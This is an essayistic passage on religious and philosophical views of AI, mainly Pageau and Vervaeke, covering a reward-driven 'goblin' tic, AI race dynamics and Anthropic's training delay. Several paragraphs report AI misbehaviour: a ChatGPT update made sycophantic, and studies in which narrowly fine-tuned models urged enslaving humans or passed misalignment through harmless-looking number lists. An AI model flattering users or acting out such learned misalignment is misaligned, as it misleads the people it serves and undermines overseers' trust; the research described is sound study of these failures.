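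Pageau's version leaves out the learning from text, which is where most of the model's patterns come from. A base model has learned the habits of millions of writers, so its output is far from random before anyone judges it, unlike a diviner's lots, which have no content of their own. The people who rate its answers want to know whether they are good, not whether they carry a message from a god, and some of the scoring doesn't involve people at all.

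This error makes his case look weaker than it is. If old motives lie in the relations between words, a machine that learns those relations is a much better place to look for them than thrown bones. Vervaeke added that the models predict what people collectively would do, and that nobody fully understands how people have encoded what matters to them in language. The comparison with divination also fits the selection process, because people reward what they like and can't always say what else they are rewarding.

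OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear case. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage a playful style had favoured answers with creature words. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and examples of it turned up in the model-written text that OpenAI used for later training. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its testers noticed the same habit.

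Pageau (2026), in *Symbolism Happens*, a video for his patrons, used the goblins to explain how symbolism works and how patterns emerge even in AI. The goblin episode supports his point that people can select for something without knowing it, but not the idea of an ancient motive taking hold, because the goblins were a verbal tic with no aim, and OpenAI traced them to a reward. Sycophancy is closer to a human motive, and the post that Willison quotes concerns an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it. Flattery is also harder to notice than a mention of goblins, because people tend to enjoy being flattered.

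The research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of data makes a model behave badly in general, is more worrying. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. When asked questions that had nothing to do with code, the model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that an unwanted trait can pass into a model through data that looks harmless. They had a misaligned model write lists of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model became misaligned too.

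Pageau might well enjoy the detail about 666. But the effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary human writing contains such hidden things. None of this research is evidence of spirits. Rewards and training data explain both the goblins and the misaligned models, and positing a spirit wouldn't have helped anyone predict or fix either.

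### Divination and sorcery

Vervaeke agreed with much of Pageau's divination argument and said he was adding to it. But he took some hope from a book by the classicist Peter Struck on divination in the ancient world. He said the Greeks strongly distinguished divination, which they took seriously and cultivated with care, from sorcery, which they criticised on moral and intellectual grounds. He concluded that people can learn to deal properly with things that exceed them and that they only partly understand.

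Schindler said that a sorcerer tries to enlist higher powers for his own ends, while a diviner tries to listen and conform to something greater than himself. Ironically, he said, the person who tries to use such a power ends up as its tool. Pageau had described the same danger to Townhead and Florence, saying that late medieval demonologists, many of whom considered themselves Christians, believed they could capture a principality and make it their servant. He admitted that everybody does this a little whenever they notice a pattern and use it to extend their reach.

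The distinction has problems as a guide to using AI. Most people ask a chatbot for things like code or a letter to the landlord, which would make them sorcerers, but by that standard anyone who uses a hammer is one too. Listening humbly is also only wise if the source deserves it. Someone who lets a sycophantic chatbot decide whether to leave a marriage is being very receptive, and is probably in more danger than someone who uses it to fix a spreadsheet.

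In 2026 Pageau turned from asking what AI is to asking whom it serves. Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul with Jonathan Pageau* (2026) presents the second question as central to a lecture he gave that May, which drew on the Holy Grail legend. According to Video Highlight's *You’ll stop using ChatGPT after listening to this* (2026), a summary of his keynote at that year's ARC conference, he took the question from the legend, in which the knights must ask whom the Grail serves. The keynote also featured the bronze head that belonged to the medieval theologian Albert the Great in another legend. Like the golem, the head has a maker, so it makes sense to ask what he wanted it for.

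## Greed, idolatry and the AI race

Pageau had a possible answer to the question of whom AI serves two years before he lectured on it. He told the 2024 panel that people should worry about the agency at work in the motives of those who build the machines, as well as in the machines themselves. He explained that when he says gods act through us, he doesn't only mean that an AI might become a god.

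### Mammon and the race

Pageau argues that companies hurry to adopt AI because each is afraid of coming last. Building it also takes huge amounts of capital, so money influences everything the builders do. Everyone can see that a company that slows down will lose, so warnings have no effect. Pageau compares this to an arms race. He pictures the race as the legs of an agency that runs through society like a program and that no individual can control. He thinks "something like mammon" is really driving AI, and that the machines hide it. He had seen the same thing at Facebook, whose makers ended up feeding people's rage.

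His example was Elon Musk. In Pageau's account, Musk had recently told Jordan Peterson that ChatGPT and OpenAI were about the most dangerous thing in the world, then decided he needed his own AI and built Grok. Pageau's point is stronger if Musk was sincere rather than hypocritical, because then even someone who believed his own warning added another company to the race.

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes similar pressures inside the industry. In a May 2026 speech, he said that every leading lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Olah (2026), in *Address by Christopher Olah*, lists the need to make money, the wish to keep up with the best research, the rivalry between countries and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". Coming from an insider, this is strong support for Pageau's view,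 though greed accounts for only part of the list.

According to Video Highlight, Pageau's ARC keynote in June 2026 also covered tech leaders who warn about AI while building it, and the fear of China that pushes societies to give up jobs and mental health to win the AI race. He now spoke of Moloch, the god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children, as well as Mammon.

### Mammon or Moloch

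Moloch was already a familiar name in discussions of AI risk. In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch*, which takes the demon from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards call it a comprehensive account of coordination problems, in which people who each act sensibly produce a result they all dislike. Ralston College lists the essay among the works Pageau mentioned in his lecture there.

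One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake a dollar a month, so none of them makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every owner installs one, they each make $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he saves $300 and loses a dollar to his own pollution. He makes $999 while the others make $699, which gives them a reason to copy him. In the AI race, careful testing corresponds to the filter.

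This is close to what Pageau described to the panel, where Vervaeke agreed that such forces were at work. But Mammon and Moloch aren't quite the same. The *Principia Discordia*, a parody of scripture, has a joke about this, which *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch’s Mad Maze* includes in a discussion of Alexander's question. A man complains to a goddess about the injustices of the world. She asks what's wrong with them if that is what people want to do. He says nobody wants them and everybody hates them, and she tells him that in that case people should stop.

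Moloch describes an outcome nobody wants, while Mammon involves people who do want it, or at least want the money more than they mind the harm. The two therefore need different remedies. Fish farmers who all hate the pollution will welcome a rule that makes everyone run a filter. If some of them care more about money than about the lake, they'll lobby against the rule and cheat once it passes. Pageau doesn't separate the two, and there is evidence of both in AI companies. When a company asks for laws that would slow itself and its rivals equally, that looks like Moloch. But the pride and ambition in Olah's list would remain under any such law.

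The story of Moloch also includes a sacrifice, which a diagram of incentives leaves out. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, traces the name to a legend about a cult so eager for military power that it made terrible sacrifices to get it. Pageau's 2026 lecture had "Sacrifice" in its title, and the idea of sacrifice may be his most useful addition to Alexander's account. A sacrifice has a victim, so anyone who hears that a country must win the AI race can ask who the victims will be.

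The sociologist Mark Carrigan dislikes talk of demons. In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse…*, Carrigan (2023) complains that the physicist Max Tegmark explained competition between capitalist firms with the folklore of Moloch instead of political economy. The complaint only partly applies to Pageau, because he says that money drives the race. But "Mammon" is folklore too, and the name doesn't identify which investors or contracts a regulator should look at.

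The economist Glen Weyl has a secular view closer to Pageau's picture of collective beings. He regards corporations as superintelligences, which would make an AI company one superintelligence building another. Vervaeke had said something similar about Kafka's bureaucracies. If Weyl is right, people have been trying for centuries, with some success, to align powerful artificial agents through company law, auditors and trade unions. Pageau offers much less guidance on controlling such agents, because he never says what Mammon does that greedy people in competition wouldn't do anyway. That makes it hard to know what would weaken it, apart from people ceasing to be greedy.

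Pageau thinks people lost control when nobody could steer the race to build AI. The usual argument about AI risk concerns a later loss of control, to a system that pursues aims its makers didn't choose and can't correct. Both can be true, and the race makes the later loss more likely because a company in a hurry checks its systems less. But Pageau believes machines can only derive from human minds, which leaves little room for a machine with aims of its own. He is clearer about the danger from whoever owns the machine.

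### The idol and its owner

Pageau told the panel that people tend to worship what they make, deciding that it is more powerful than they are and putting it above themselves. When they do this with an AI system, their deference gives power to the companies and people who control it. Pageau thinks this can happen without anyone, perhaps even the owners, intending it. He had discussed idolatry the year before with Jacob Howland, a scholar of classical philosophy. Mosaic's *Artificial Intelligence and Idolatry in the Garden of Eden* (2023) recommends their conversation as unusually clear and notes that it ranges from Plato's *Phaedrus* to the Book of Revelation.

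As an example, Pageau told the panel that about six months earlier the Quebec government had sent a survey to students, including his daughter, but not to their parents. It asked whether they would be willing to tell their problems to an AI counsellor. As Pageau recalled it, the attraction was that an AI has no human prejudice. He was struck by how quickly people in power had thought of placing AI above us.

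The survey falls well short of showing idolatry. A teenager might prefer a machine simply because a counsellor could gossip with other staff. The claim about prejudice is more revealing, because it presents the machine as a fairer judge than any human, although it learned from human writing and a company decides how it behaves. Schindler mentioned the philosopher Robert Spaemann's principle that once people define something by what it achieves, they can replace it with anything that achieves the same. By that principle, if a counsellor is just a source of unbiased advice, there isn't much reason to employ a person.

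Pageau's favourite illustration of this comes from Revelation 13. A beast rises from the sea and people worship it. A second beast tells them to make an image of the first, gives the image breath so that it can speak, and has those who refuse to worship it killed. Pageau stresses that something else makes the image speak. He told Townhead and Florence that "whoever or whatever" controls AI will have the real power.

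The chapter fits his argument even better than his summary suggests. The public builds the image, the second beast operates it, and the first beast receives the worship, so the people who do the work neither control the image nor benefit from it. A few verses later, nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark, which connects the chapter to Mammon as well. But for centuries readers have matched Revelation to their own enemies equally well, so the fit is no evidence that the chapter is about AI.

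The image reflects a worry that many secular writers share, that AI could concentrate power in very few hands. One of the panellists, apparently Pageau, asked whether someone with the keys to OpenAI's models couldn't "manifest the God of War and win". The secular argument doesn't depend on anyone worshipping AI. A government needs less consent from soldiers and clerks when machines can do their work. Idolatry would explain why people might hand over that power willingly. Pageau doesn't say how much deference counts as idolatry, though. A driver who follows the satnav into a field has trusted a machine too much but hasn't worshipped it, and by Damick's standard, worship takes more than attention.

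In the 2022 golem conversation, one of Pageau's guests thought that people would always sense something wrong with an artificial being, as they do with a heavily auto-tuned voice, and that this would protect them. Pageau asked what would happen if people "deify that oddity". He said the sacred also feels like something not quite human that pulls you towards it, so an uncanny machine could produce a perverse copy of that feeling. The other guest said that companies want predictable products, but conceded that odd results might arise by accident. Pageau expected to see something of the kind. Designers, by contrast, usually treat uncanniness as a fault that puts people off.

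In 2022, the guests also took some comfort from the poor quality of LaMDA's writing, though that comfort is now dated. One called it mediocre and hoped the effect would be less frightening if people declared such programs conscious too early, while the flaws still showed.

### Vervaeke's silicon sages

Alexander's answer to Moloch is a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition. The hosts of Very Bad Wizards complain about this transhumanist ending, and Pageau would presumably call such a superintelligence an idol. Vervaeke wants a humbler answer, which he argued for in an April 2023 video essay that The Symbolic World lists as *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*, and he summarised his argument for the panel.

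He distinguished intelligence from rationality. Intelligent creatures deceive themselves, and rationality is the ability to notice and correct this, which requires caring about the truth. He thought that language models were becoming highly intelligent and highly irrational, since they made things up and didn't care that they did. He argued that people would eventually have to choose whether to give them a real ability to correct themselves. That would mean giving them something to care about, and he believed that only a thing that maintains its own existence can care about anything.

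If people cross that threshold, Vervaeke expects fixed rules to fail, because a system that can transform itself won't stay within them. He would instead mentor the machines, raising them as people raise children, by teaching and example. He would align them to what is true, good and beautiful rather than to us, or, speaking loosely, "align them to God". However powerful they became, they would still be tiny beside the complexity of the world, and he hopes that discovering this would make them humble. They might then become enlightened and help us do the same. They might fail to become enlightened, which would show us what is special about human beings. Or they might leave, like the AI in the film *Her*, though he thinks this is the least likely outcome.

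Some of Vervaeke's supporting evidence is out of date. He told the panel that the models could score in the top tenth on a law exam but couldn't write a good school essay in philosophy. He also said that people's results on one kind of test predict their results on another, but the models' results didn't, and he concluded that the models lacked general intelligence. He was describing the models of 2023 and early 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now says that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Better models don't refute Vervaeke's claim about caring, which doesn't depend on exam results, but they do weaken his suggestion that machines need to care before they can be broadly capable.

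Pageau doubted that such machines could be sages. In most wisdom traditions, he said, the wise are nearly invisible. Christ compares the kingdom of heaven to a seed and a pearl, and the Orthodox speak of unknown people whose prayers hold up the world. When a wise person becomes too visible, Pageau said, we find him annoying and want to kill him. AI systems have enormous reach and exist because of the money behind them, and Pageau thought this "brings the probability way down" that they could be wise. He pictured a sage as someone who sits still and gives advice but doesn't do much, and investors seem unlikely to pay for that.

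Vervaeke replied that anyone who can imagine machines far more intelligent than us should also be able to imagine them far more caring and humble. He said that Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha adapted themselves to whoever was in front of them. But being able to imagine such machines doesn't give anyone a reason to build them, and Pageau's doubt was about who would pay for them. Vervaeke thought that money would help in the end, because companies would lose millions when their machines did stupid and destructive things, and would then want machines that correct themselves. This seems right for mistakes that cost the company money, but the market won't do much to make machines wiser when the harm falls on someone else or the customer enjoys it.

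He also found hope in a practical obstacle. Engineers can copy intelligence from the people around them because it is common, but wisdom is rare, so anyone who wants wise machines needs wiser people first.

Schindler was more worried about the opposite process, in which people align themselves to machines. He said most discussions assume we'll stay the same while the machines change. But when a drug treats part of a psychological disorder, people start to reinterpret the mind to suit the drug. He expected AI to design homes, bus routes and menus, and people to slowly conform to them. Drawing on Walter Ong, a scholar of media and language, he described technology as an extension of consciousness that people enter when they use it. If the intelligence they enter is heartless, they may pick up heartless habits.

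The fear that people will become a little more like the AI they use is probably the easiest of the panel's fears to study, because it doesn't require any view about angels or about what machines are. Researchers could compare how people write, or how patiently they listen to their friends, before and after years of daily use. This fear is also a less dramatic form of Pageau's idol problem, since it doesn't involve anyone worshipping anything.

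### Anthropic's delay

At the panel, Pageau said calls to slow down weren't reaching anybody. Vervaeke objected that people inside the AI companies were listening to him, and put the chance of changing course well above zero but far below 70%. Two and a half years later, there is some evidence to judge both claims by.

In November 2026 Anthropic chose, without an accident prompting it, to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mostly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei announced the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post, added that Anthropic was also moving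 a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how far the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. His median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) is two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because research continues during the delay. So a company can make what it considers a large sacrifice and barely change the outcome, which is roughly what one would expect from Pageau's account of the race.

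Other measures look more effective. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if it kept this up throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would cause a delay of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the pace depends a good deal on the rules people adopt, which a story about an uncontrollable agency doesn't explain very well.

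Amodei's view challenges Pageau's more directly, because he thinks competition can also push companies towards caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He calls this the race to the top and says it counteracts a race to the bottom that he admits is "very real". But he runs one of the competitors, and his main evidence is his own experience of hiring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is impatient with Amodei's optimism, and complains in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI wants to pace its work too, which is at least the kind of response Amodei hopes for.

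Amodei also considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead. They disagree about whether rivals can make a deal, which the panel had already debated with nuclear weapons as the example. Vervaeke said that the horror of the bomb had led countries to constrain it. Schindler replied that they had kept improving their weapons anyway, and asked whether anyone had ever decided that the weapons were powerful enough. Vervaeke pointed to the SALT arms treaties, but granted that governments had found ways around them. The American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than in the 1980s,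 but the reductions took decades, and both countries still have enough weapons to destroy each other.

Pageau's remedies, as Video Highlight summarises them, are personal and educational. He wants people to ask whom they serve, look after their memories and friendships, pray, and teach the arts. If greed drives the race, these remedies could help slowly, but they wouldn't stop a company that is afraid of its rivals. Pope Leo XIV asks nearly the same question as Pageau, about what purpose AI should serve, but draws a more practical conclusion. In a speech on 30 October 2026 that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Report from the Vatican*, he said that the future of AI "is not pre-determined" and that people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and, when necessary, reject them.
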